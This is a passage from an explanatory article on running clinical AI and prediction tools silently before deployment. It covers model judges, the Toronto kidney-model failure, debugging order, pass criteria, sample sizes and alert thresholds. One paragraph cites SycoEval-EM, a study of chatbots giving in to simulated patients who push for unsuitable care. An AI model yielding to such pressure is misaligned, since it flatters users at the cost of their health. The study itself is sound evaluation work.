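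Because physicians' time is expensive, many researchers now use other language models as judges. The Penda results show why this is attractive but risky. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians on whether there was an error in the patient's history slightly more than they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.28 against 0.26). But its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult, whereas the physicians' ratings showed 13%. OpenAI made both the judge and the model used in AI Consult, and it funded the study. Models from one company may have similar criteria for good notes, which could explain some of the gap. Bassett and colleagues reduced this risk by using three judges from different companies and adjusting their scores to match those of the human panels.

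A model judge can also agree with physicians on one question but not on another. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to simulated patients who push for unsuitable care. Its panel of three model judges matched two physicians almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But the physicians labeled the chatbot as having dodged the issue in 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations, and the model judges never used that label. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. For a silent run, the most important criterion to check is harm, and physicians should keep scoring a random sample of the answers that the judge rates as safe.

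## What silent runs have found, and how to trace a drop in performance

Published silent runs range from complete failure to results that almost match those of earlier tests. The most instructive is a failure at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, because the team published each step of its search for the cause.

### The Toronto kidney study

Infants with hydronephrosis have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Many recover without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. Kwong and colleagues wanted a model to predict from ultrasound images alone which children would need surgery.

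They developed it on 1,643 cases from 294 children, counting each kidney at each scan as a separate case. The AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of these cases. Because missing an obstruction is worse than raising a false alarm, they set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

The silent run lasted from August to December 2020 and covered 523 cases from 150 new patients; 136 of the kidneys were obstructed. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than random ranking, and the model flagged every kidney.

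The team considered three possible causes of the drop. The children were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed cases, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and processing. The table shows the results of testing each explanation and then running the repaired model on a further set of cases.

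| Version of the model | Cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | 2020 run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and kidney side added | 2020 run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with every age set to zero | 2020 run | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with every side set to zero | 2020 run | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Images converted to JPEG, age and side included | 2020 run | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
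| Images converted to JPEG, images only | 2020 run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, age and side included | Follow-up run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, images only | Follow-up run | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Adding each child's age and which kidney was imaged to the model's inputs barely helped. The problem was the file type, as the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Applying the same processing steps to the PNGs made no difference, but saving the processed images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

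Kwong and colleagues don't explain why the format mattered. JPEG compression discards fine detail, but saving and reloading an image can also change the scale of its pixel values. A wrong scale seems the more likely cause, because the model apparently gave almost every image the same score. With this many cases, random scores would produce an AUROC from about 0.44 to 0.56, but the published confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.50, as it would if nearly all the scores were tied. Younger patients would not have caused those ties, so the first result already suggested a software problem.

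The team then retrained the model on the old and new cases together and tested it on another 711 cases from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side included and 0.92 without them, so the two factors the team tested first were unnecessary.

Despite its high AUROC, the model raised many false alarms. At the chosen threshold, it flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but also about 293 of the 636 others, so only one flagged kidney in five was obstructed. The model would be much more useful for ruling out obstruction, since about 343 of the 345 kidneys it didn't flag were unobstructed. Some of the false alarms may turn out to be correct, because the reference standard was surgery, which some of the more recent patients may not have had yet.

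Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup with obstructed cases. Kwong and colleagues write that specificity was above 50% in all subgroups, but their figures show 48% for children with hydronephrosis on the left side only. Some subgroups are too small to support any conclusion. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six of their 112 cases were obstructed, so the true figure could be as low as 54%. Only one of the 279 cases from children with both kidneys affected was obstructed.

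Each prediction in the study took less than a minute. Of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Those who didn't worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

### The order of checks

The Toronto team tested age and kidney side before file format, so its first three attempts addressed the wrong cause. It makes sense to start with checks that are quick and give a clear answer, and whose failure would make the later checks meaningless. That gives this order:

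1. Software and data format
2. Missing inputs
3. Patient mix
4. Clinical practice
5. The model itself

Before any of these, the hospital should check that the drop is real, because a change in scoring method can look like a change in performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. The definition of the outcome also affects the AUROC. In the Massachusetts sepsis run, Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that compared its own 0.62 or 0.85 with another hospital's 0.86 or 0.94 could spend weeks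 looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

**Software and data format.** The best test is to replay a few dozen old cases through the live system and compare the new scores with the old ones. The patients are the same, so any difference must come from the software or the data. The test takes perhaps a day, and replaying old scans exported in the new format would have exposed the Toronto problem. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* describes a similar precaution. Before testing two lung-cancer models on patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the researchers ran both on a public dataset and matched the published results. When one model then did badly on the hospital's patients, they could rule out a faulty installation.

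Replaying old data won't detect a change in how the inputs are measured. During CHARTwatch's silent run, the laboratory at St. Michael's Hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. Pou-Prom and colleagues had to rescale the new values before the model could use them. The team should also plot each input's recent values against its older ones. A sudden jump on a single date usually means new equipment, new units or new software, because the patient population rarely changes that quickly.

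**Missing inputs.** Next, the team compares how often each field is blank in live use and in the development data. To test whether a missing field explains the drop, they can delete it from the old test cases until it is blank as often as in live use, then measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls to the live level, the missing field is probably the cause, but if accuracy hardly changes, they can look for another cause.

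This check has to come before any comparison of patients, because missing data can make patients look different. For instance, if results from the intensive-care laboratory stop arriving, the average patient will appear healthier.

**Patient mix.** A model's overall performance can drop even if it works as well as before for each kind of patient. In the Massachusetts run, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues point out that nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, which makes it harder to pick out those who will develop sepsis. Visits by patients sent home from the emergency department made up 68% of the data, and few of those patients had sepsis. Over whole visits, the AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. If a hospital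 ran the same model only on admitted patients, it might conclude that the model had failed.

The solution is to measure accuracy separately for each group. If accuracy within each group matches the earlier figures, the overall drop comes from a change in the mix of groups, not in the model. If accuracy has fallen in every group, the drop has another cause.

**Clinical practice.** Doctors may start ordering different tests, treating earlier or operating less often, which changes both the model's inputs and the outcomes. In the Toronto kidney study, the share of children with an obstruction was 18% in the original data, 30% in the 2020 run and 14% in the follow-up. Since "obstructed" meant that the child had surgery, these swings could reflect sicker referrals, a change in surgeons' decisions or shorter follow-up. Only comparing similar children can separate the effect of sicker referrals from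 the other two, so this check comes after patient mix. Data alone will rarely settle the question, and asking the clinicians what has changed is often quickest.

If nothing else explains the drop, the problem is probably the model itself, which relied on patterns that existed only in the old data. The team can recalibrate it, retrain it or abandon it. Retraining before ruling out other causes can hide a fault in the inputs, because it often improves performance whatever the cause of the drop. The retrained model adapts to the fault and may fail again when someone repairs the data feed.

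A drop in performance may have several causes at once. El Arab and colleagues reviewed studies that traced instability to changes in patients, laboratory tests, scanners, image labels and the routing of cases, and one of those studies found several of these changes at a single group of hospitals. The team should measure accuracy again after each repair until it has accounted for the whole drop. In Toronto, converting the files restored most of the AUROC, but specificity was still only 32%, less than half the original figure.

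### A drop without a published explanation

In the Great Ormond Street silent run of 1,052 admissions, the model predicted whether a child with heart disease would stay for one to three days or for longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model was right 88% of the time on test data and 77.6% of the time in the silent run, although the paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 76.6%. The paper calls these results consistent with the earlier test, but the error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%.

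A different mix of short and long stays explains little of this. Short stays made up 27% of the test set, and the published figures imply that they made up roughly 37% of live admissions. The model is worse at recognizing short stays, so the change would lower its accuracy, but only to about 87%. Most of the drop occurred within both groups:

| | Test data | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Short stays correctly identified | 79% | 70% |
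| Long stays correctly identified | 91% | 82% |

The paper suggests that short stays are inherently harder to predict, especially in children. That may be true, but they were just as hard to predict in the test data, and accuracy for long stays fell by the same amount.

Missing inputs look like a better explanation. The developers trained the model on everything recorded on the first day in hospital, but the silent run made its predictions on admission. If that means on arrival, many of the first day's blood tests and drugs would not have been in the record yet. The developers also assumed that the diagnosis codes in old records had been available from the first day. If staff entered some of them later, the original test results were too high. The hospital could test both explanations by rerunning the model on the same 1,052 admissions with the complete first-day record. If accuracy returned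 to 88%, the fix would be to run the model a day later or retrain it on what is known at admission.

CHARTwatch had a smaller shortfall. Clinicians at St. Michael's had said they would accept about two false alerts for each correct one, and the team chose a threshold that gave 1.5 on past data. The ratio rose to 2.3 in the silent run and 2.7 after go-live. Patient mix may explain part of the gap. The team left very short and very long stays out of the data used to set the threshold but included them in the silent run, because live alerts would have to cover them.

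### Why a repaired system needs fresh cases

Once a team has used a set of cases to find and repair a fault, those cases can no longer provide a fair test. The Toronto team, for example, added the 2020 cases to its training data, so testing the retrained model on them would have shown little about its accuracy on new patients.

Repairs that don't involve retraining can appear to work by chance, because teams usually try several changes and keep the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and a hospital tests each on 100 patients with the condition. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average by chance, and the hospital would credit the repair with six points of improvement that didn't exist. In practice, versions of one model make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

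The jump from 0.50 to 0.85 is too large to be luck, and it shows that the file format was the problem without the need for new patients. A replay can immediately confirm that the repaired software produces the correct scores. But the hospital also needs to know how accurate the repaired system is, and the follow-up run's 0.91 is much better evidence of that than the 0.85. Kwong and colleagues present the two figures together as a sign that performance was robust across two independent datasets. However, the figures come from different versions of the model, and the team found the repair using the cases that produced the 0.85.

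The Toronto team set its threshold for a sensitivity of 90% and got 97%, so a higher threshold would probably have reduced false alarms without missing too many obstructions. If the team now used the follow-up cases to choose a new threshold, it would also need another set of cases to test it.

Fresh cases should also come from new patients. Children with hydronephrosis return every few months, and a model could do well on a child whose earlier scans were in its training data. Repeated scans also make a test look bigger than it is. The 75 obstructed cases in the follow-up run came from only 28 children. Kwong and colleagues treated each scan as independent, so the uncertainty in sensitivity is probably greater than their published range of 93% to 100%.

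### Runs in which accuracy held up

The table compares the main silent runs described so far, along with EAGLE, the lung-cancer model.

| Tool and hospital | Measure | Earlier figure | Silent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Mass General Brigham | AUROC | 0.84 to 0.88 (at other hospitals) | 0.89 |
| Lung-cancer mutation (EAGLE), Memorial Sloan Kettering | AUROC | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| Gut infection, Michigan | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.767 |
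| Abnormal calcium test, Stanford | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Abnormal sodium test, Stanford | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Deterioration (CHARTwatch), St. Michael's | Positive predictive value | 40% | 31% |
| Length of stay, Great Ormond Street | Accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| Kidney obstruction, Toronto | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

EAGLE is the clearest success. Memorial Sloan Kettering normally looks for EGFR gene mutations with a rapid laboratory test, which takes about two days, and then full genetic sequencing, which takes about 18. Both use up tissue from a very small biopsy, whereas EAGLE needs only an image of a slide that pathologists already prepare. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose using EAGLE with two cutoffs. The hospital would run the rapid test only if the score fell between them. Every patient who screened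 positive would still get sequencing.

The team chose three pairs of cutoffs using earlier slides, then ran the model silently from May to August 2024 on 197 samples from primary tumours. Results were available in a median of 44 minutes. With the loosest cutoffs, the hospital could have skipped 43% of rapid tests, as the team had predicted. With the strictest, it could have skipped 18%, compared with the predicted 25%.

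With the loosest cutoffs, 96.3% of the negative results were correct, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier years. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the new procedure is no worse than the old one. But the confidence interval runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the new procedure could still be slightly worse.

Some false positives had mutations in other genes with similar effects on the tumour, such as ERBB2. Tumours with an EGFR mutation but a low score often came from samples that were mostly blood or had few intact fragments of tissue. A hospital could send samples like these straight to the laboratory test.

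The good result applies only to primary tumours. The run also processed 118 slides from metastatic tumours, on which the model was already known to be weaker, with an AUROC of 0.76 before the run. When other researchers tested EAGLE on 1,759 Dana-Farber patients, about 60% of whom had slides from a primary tumour, the AUROC was 0.83. The fairer comparison is with the 0.85 that EAGLE achieved at Memorial Sloan Kettering on a mixture of primary and metastatic slides, rather than the 0.89 for primary tumours alone.

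In the Massachusetts sepsis run, accuracy stayed stable from week to week. This may be because Dutta and colleagues had trained the model on about 250,000 visits to their own hospitals from the previous year. But stable accuracy doesn't make a tool useful, and at least half of the alerts were wrong at every threshold. At the threshold of 9, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis. The paper doesn't report whether the hospitals decided to switch the alerts on.

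El Arab and colleagues describe another stable run, from a 2023 study by Schinkel and others. It tested a model that helps decide which patients need blood cultures. The team hid the output from clinicians and tracked the model's accuracy alongside admissions, the mix of patients and the share of cultures that were positive or contaminated. The model stayed accurate as conditions changed. Tracking these figures during a run helps because, if accuracy falls, the team already has the data for the patient-mix and clinical-practice checks.

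### Fixed rules and delirium alerts

A fixed rule has no training data, so there is no earlier accuracy figure to compare with a silent run. Instead, the team can estimate how many alerts to expect by applying the rule to past records. If the hidden alert fires far more or less often than expected, the team makes the same checks in the same order, except that the last step is to ask whether the rule itself is sensible.

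The clearest published fault comes from the Dallas swallowing alert, which missed oral drugs that doctors had ordered "as needed". The software did what the team had asked for, so the mistake was in the specification. Basit and colleagues report no complaints after go-live about the alert appearing in the wrong place. The first silent month of the Carolinas opioid alert was partly a test of the programming, but Seymour and colleagues describe only changes to the criteria. With the revised criteria, the alert would have fired at about 22% of visits where a clinician prescribed one of the drugs, or 1.3% of all visits.

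Many silent runs of fixed rules only count alerts. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* describes a 30-day silent run of kidney-injury alerts on 14 wards at four Calgary hospitals. The aim was to find out how often the alerts fired, for which stage of injury, in which locations and for patients on which drugs. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that silent testing also provides information about accuracy, which helps them decide whether to introduce an alert at all.

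Silent runs of delirium alerts are harder to find. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reviewed 29 studies of models that predict delirium, a state of acute confusion, and only a minority of the studies tested a model prospectively or in a hospital's workflow. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports results from 13 months of live use. A blog post by Yesil (2026), *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, points to a newer study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested a Mount Sinai model at a second hospital, also in live use.

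Live results can't replace a silent run of a delirium model, because staff often miss delirium unless they look for it. In the 13-month study, detection rose fourfold after the model went live. If staff look harder at the patients the model flags, they will find more delirium among them, and the model will seem more accurate than it is. In a silent run, alerts can't influence whom staff check, but some correct alerts will count as false because nobody checked the patient. A silent run for delirium therefore needs its own screening of a random sample of patients, by staff who don't know the model's scores.

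### Rejected tools and unpublished runs

None of these runs led a hospital to announce that it had abandoned a tool. The Toronto team rejected its first model, then repaired it. The closest case is the old version of Epic's sepsis model, which four American health systems left running in the background after they had replaced it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 visits. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts would have been correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's.

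The comparison slightly favours the new version, because each of the four health systems had adjusted it to local data. But the comparison came after clinicians at all four had been receiving the old version's alerts.

Rejections must be more common than the published record suggests. A hospital that drops a tool after a silent run has little reason to take months to write a paper about it, and a vendor has even less. Nobody appears to have measured this publication bias for silent runs, but there is reason to suspect it in related research. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported positive main results. That share may be high partly because researchers only take promising tools to a trial, which is less true of silent runs.

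Even moderate publication bias would greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose hospitals complete 200 silent runs and half succeed. If 30 of the successful runs and 5 of the failures are published, 86% of the published runs will be successes. The 75 published runs that Campanella and colleagues cite therefore can't be used to estimate how often tools pass.

The failures that get published are probably unusual too. The Toronto study makes a good paper because the team found a single cause and repaired it. A run in which accuracy dropped for no clear reason and the hospital gave up would be much harder to write about. Published studies may therefore make failures look easier to repair than they usually are.

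Authors can also choose how to describe a result. Adelaide University's review found that silent runs vary widely in what they measure, which leaves a lot of room to emphasize the best figure or, as in the Great Ormond Street paper, to call a ten-point drop consistent. Hospitals could prevent much of this by publicly registering each run before it starts, with the main measure and the result they expect. Other hospitals could then at least count the runs that never produced a paper.

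## Deciding whether to switch the alerts on

### Writing the pass criteria first

A silent run produces dozens of figures, and a team that has worked on a tool for a year can usually find some good ones. In the Massachusetts sepsis run, the AUROC depended on the definition of sepsis. If the hospitals had required at least 0.87, the team could have passed or failed the model by choosing a definition afterwards. Writing the criteria before the run prevents this. It also protects a good tool from colleagues who never wanted it and could always find a figure to object to.

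The table gives a model set for an invented hospital unit that admits 200 patients a month, of whom 10 deteriorate.

| Area | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Completion | At least 90% of eligible admissions have a timely score and a confirmed outcome |
| Accuracy | The whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 70%, and at least 25% of alerts are correct |
| Comparison | The tool catches more cases than the unit's current warning score at the same number of alerts |
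| Subgroups | Sensitivity is at least 65% in every group with 20 or more events, and the hospital reports smaller groups as untested |
| Alert load | No more than one alert a day on average, after applying the repeat-alert rule |
| Timing | At least half of the correct alerts come an hour or more before clinicians' first recorded response |

The numbers are only examples. The staff who would answer the alerts should set the alert limit, and the timing limit should depend on how long the treatment takes to arrange. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends checking calibration and how often patients fall outside what the model can support. Calibration matters most if clinicians will see the risk as a percentage.

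It is easy to forget to compare a new tool with the simple score many wards already use, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The tool has to improve on that score to justify the trouble. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three commercial AI scores with three simple ones on the same patients at seven hospitals in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. They used past records, but a hospital can make the same comparison during a silent run by calculating the simple score in the background.

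The plan also has to cover unclear results. If the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 62% to 81%, the tool has neither passed nor failed the 70% test. Approving such tools favours short runs, because a small sample rarely proves that a tool is bad. It is better to decide in advance to extend the run once, to a stated number of events, and to reject the tool if the result is still unclear.

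### Turning the criteria into a decision

A single yes or no wastes information, since a tool with a broken data feed and a tool that narrowly misses one target need different responses. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe software that sorts results into four decisions. They built it to approve updates to medical AI, but a hospital could use the same logic at the end of a silent run. The software checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies. These are the main settings for a sepsis model:

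| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity is below 65% | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version | Clinical review |
| 3 | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of the above | Approve |

The order prevents a good result on one measure from cancelling a safety failure on another. Afdideh and colleagues tested the logic on past intensive-care records, partly by altering the data to trigger each decision. One version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, which was well above the floor, but it went to clinical review because the first version had scored 2.1 points higher, at 72.3%. Another, trained on deliberately corrupted data, had a sensitivity of 42.8%, and the software rejected it.

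A separate alarm covers the version already in use. The software can approve a new version while raising an alarm about the old one, which would be a reason to replace the old one sooner. A hospital switching on its first tool has no old version to check.

The system has weaknesses that a hospital should fix before copying it. If 50% of the inputs have shifted, the new version gets only conditional approval. If 80% have shifted, it gets full approval, and the shift alone doesn't trigger the alarm unless it exceeds 90%. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap deliberately, to keep the software from switching repeatedly between two responses, but a larger shift should never lead to a milder decision. The check for shifted inputs also needs a lot of patients. On real data from a second hospital, it reached the 30% mark in all batches of 500 patients but in only 11% of batches of 200.

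The thresholds are illustrative, and the test doesn't measure how well the sepsis model could predict sepsis, because the model used data from each patient's entire stay. The test does show that a borderline decision can change with the sample of patients. When the team repeatedly resampled its 4,067 test patients, the version sent to clinical review got the same decision only 59% of the time.

For a silent run, "approve" could mean going live in stages, and "conditional approval" could mean going live on one unit with extra checks. Under "clinical review", a panel with the authority to say no would examine the missed cases and false alarms. Afdideh and colleagues suggest removing conditional approval for high-risk systems that act on their own, because closer monitoring is not a safe compromise when a single error could be severe.

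### How long the run should last

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition, since patients without it contribute nothing. The usual formula for the number of events needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 10 points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² = 61.5, which rounds up to 62 events. On the hypothetical unit, 5% of patients deteriorate.

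| Margin of error | Events | Patients | Time at 200 admissions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | About 6 months |
| 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | About 2 years |

Halving the margin takes four times as long. A 5% event rate is realistic for deterioration in hospital. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* found deterioration in 4.6% of 111,346 hospital stays, counting rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At 4.6%, the unit would need about 1,350 patients to observe 62 events. If only 80% of cases yield a timely score and a known outcome, it would need almost 1,700 patients, which would take more than eight months.

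These figures are enough to estimate sensitivity, but testing whether it exceeds 70% takes more events. With 62 events, the tool must catch at least 50 for the confidence interval to stay above 70%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would be acceptable, but it would pass only about half the time. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass almost nine times in ten. To give the 80% tool a four-in-five chance of passing, the unit would need about 150 events, or 15 months.

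Measuring the tool's sensitivity in subgroups takes even more data. If one group accounts for a fifth of the 62 events, the estimate for that group is based on about 12 patients and has a margin of error of about 23 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take two and a half years. A six-month run can therefore show whether the tool fails badly in one group, but not whether it works slightly worse there. The hospital can keep measuring after go-live, although the alerts will then affect the results.

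Large hospitals collect events much faster. A hospital with three events a day would reach 62 in three weeks and 246 in less than three months. It should probably run the silent period for longer than three weeks anyway, to cover weekends, a change of junior doctors and ideally a winter, when respiratory infections change the mix of patients.

### Failures that never appeared

A run may also pass without a single case of some dangerous failure, such as a score attached to the wrong patient. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the failure happens with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

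(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,240 patients without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,240, or about 1 in 413, according to the rule of three. The unit admits 2,400 patients a year, so it could see up to six such failures annually.

Only cases that someone checked count towards n. If a language model gives advice on 5,000 patients and physicians review 300 of the answers at random without finding anything harmful, the upper limit on harmful answers is 1%, or 50 of the 5,000. Testing for rare and severe failures is faster with invented cases designed to provoke them, but these can't show how often the failures would happen in practice.

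### Choosing the threshold

The team can use the stored scores to calculate which alerts any threshold would have triggered. Suppose three patients deteriorate each day at a large hospital, and the team is considering two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 12 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 36% |
| Correct alerts a day | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| False alarms a day | 9.6 | 3.2 |
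| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

The seven extra alerts a day show the trade-off more clearly than the averages do. They find 0.6 more patients a day, so staff would have to answer about 12 extra alerts to find one more patient. If each assessment takes 15 minutes, that is almost three hours of work per additional patient. The work could be worthwhile if early treatment often prevents a death, but wasted if the ward would have noticed the same patient an hour later.

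The lower threshold could even help fewer people. If staff respond to 90% of alerts when there are five a day, they act on 1.62 correct alerts a day. With 12 alerts a day, they would have to respond to at least 68% to act on as many correct ones, and people tend to become less attentive as false alarms increase. A silent run can't measure this response rate. A hospital unsure between two thresholds therefore has some reason to start with the higher one, because lowering it later is easier than regaining the attention of staff who have learned to ignore the alert.

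Another option is to use both. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates a patient's risk of serious decline. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group first examined how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then corrected the tool's oversensitivity. It set green, yellow and red tiers, with red starting at 60, and sent alerts to the rapid response team, a mobile group of critical-care staff, rather than to the bedside nurse or attending doctor. A tiered system still needs a limit on the number of alerts each group of recipients gets, because yellow alerts that nobody has time to read add clutter and don't help staff find patients at risk.

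If the team uses data from the silent run to pick an alert threshold, it needs to test that threshold on cases it didn't use to pick it, just as it would for a repair. The team can pick the threshold on the first part of the run and test it on the rest, or choose one threshold before the run starts.

### Repeat alerts and the planned alert rate

Alerts need a rule for repeats, because a tool that updates every 15 minutes could otherwise send nearly a hundred a day about one patient. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a deterioration tool that updates every 20 minutes but sends no more alerts about a patient for six hours after each page. RWJBarnabas blocks alerts for patients who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, or who are already receiving intensive or comfort care (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly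 to Rapid Response Teams*).

A long quiet period can delay an important alert. If a nurse checks a patient at 8:00 and finds nothing wrong, a six-hour quiet period would delay the alert for a sharp decline at 10:00 until 14:00. The hospital could let a large rise in the score override the quiet period. It should test the rule with and without the override on the silent data, since the override will bring back some of the repeat alerts.

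*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much these rules matter and how easily the actual alert rate can differ from the planned one. The November 2026 study used recordings of operations at a hospital in Seoul. Every five minutes, the models predicted how far and for how long a patient's blood pressure would fall below a set level in the next 15 minutes. Zhao chose thresholds on one group of about 500 patients, allowing at most 0.25 false alerts an hour, then applied them unchanged to about 500 others. The table shows the results for one model under three rules, each with its own threshold.

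| Rule | False alerts an hour | All alerts an hour | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert whenever the score is above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.53 | 13.4% |
| Wait for two high scores in a row | 0.23 | 0.44 | 16.3% |
| Once on, stay on until the score falls to half the threshold | 0.19 | 0.45 | 13.8% |

The main models produced between 0.15 and 0.23 false alerts an hour, all below the planned 0.25. Testing on new patients explains part of such a gap. Zhao's method also allowed only 31 possible thresholds, so the best of them could already have been under the limit. The error here was toward too few alerts, which reduces sensitivity, but a different group of patients could just as easily have pushed the rate over the limit.

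The third column would surprise clinicians more. Zhao's limit covered only alerts that were not followed by a drop in pressure. It excluded repeats and alerts that came when the pressure was already low, so the total was around twice the planned figure. A hospital should set its limit on all alerts, because staff have to deal with every one.

Zhao also counted each alert towards only one episode of low pressure. Otherwise, an alert that stayed on for a whole operation would get credit for predicting every episode. Under this stricter count, the best model caught 96 of 589 episodes, with a median warning of six minutes. Zhao concludes that the results don't support a claim of reliable early warning, even though the models forecast blood pressure much better than a method based on the latest reading. Because the study replayed old recordings, it can't show how the alert rate would change once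 anaesthetists started treating patients in response to the alerts.

### Whether the alert would have come first

An alert that fires after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is correct but useless. The silent run records when each alert would have appeared, so the hospital can compare that time with when clinicians recognized the problem. Nobody records when a doctor first suspects the problem, so the hospital has to use a recorded event as a substitute. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* lists four: a note of suspicion, tests, treatment, and a formal diagnosis. It recommends repeating the analysis with different substitutes.

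How early an alert appears can depend on which event it is compared with. Suppose a sepsis alert would have fired at 10:00. The nurse wrote "looks unwell" at 9:30, the doctor ordered blood cultures at 11:00, and the patient received the first antibiotic at 12:30. The alert would have come two and a half hours before treatment and an hour before the test order, but half an hour after the nurse's note. A vendor would naturally quote the two and a half hours. The hospital should use the earliest reliable sign that staff suspected sepsis. It should also decide beforehand how to treat routine tests, since a blood test that every patient gets doesn't show suspicion.

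Messages between staff may also show whether clinicians were already worried about a patient. The study of clinical pages found that care teams had paged about the patient in the 24 hours before 87% of deteriorations, but in the last six hours before only 46%. Many pages are about routine matters, so these figures overstate how often anyone was worried. Still, more than half of deteriorations had no page in the last six hours, which suggests that an earlier warning could often help during that time.

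A stricter test is to check whether the patient's change was already recognizable when the alert fired. In a staged chart review, as described earlier, blinded reviewers judge whether the record up to each of several fixed times shows a departure from the expected course. If they say no at 4:00 and yes at 8:00, the change became recognizable somewhere in between. An alert at 9:00 followed by a doctor's first order at 11:00 would then be good evidence that the tool detected the change before the team responded. An alert at 3:00 would be a forecast, since nobody could have seen the change yet. This review takes far more work than comparing timestamps, so a hospital might do it for a random sample of cases and use timestamps for the rest.

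The amount of warning needed depends on how long clinicians take to respond. Six minutes may help an anaesthetist standing next to the patient with a drug ready, but a ward team could take longer than that to reach the bed.

### What silence cannot show

Even an early and accurate alert helps a patient only if several later steps succeed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate these steps in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*: the output enters the decision, the clinician follows or modifies it, the patient receives the intended treatment, and the outcome follows. Suppose a tool flags 80% of cases, clinicians consider 70% of those alerts, act on 60% of the ones they consider, and deliver the treatment in time for 90% of those patients. The alert would change treatment for about 30% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9), but the silent run would measure only the 80%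 that were flagged.

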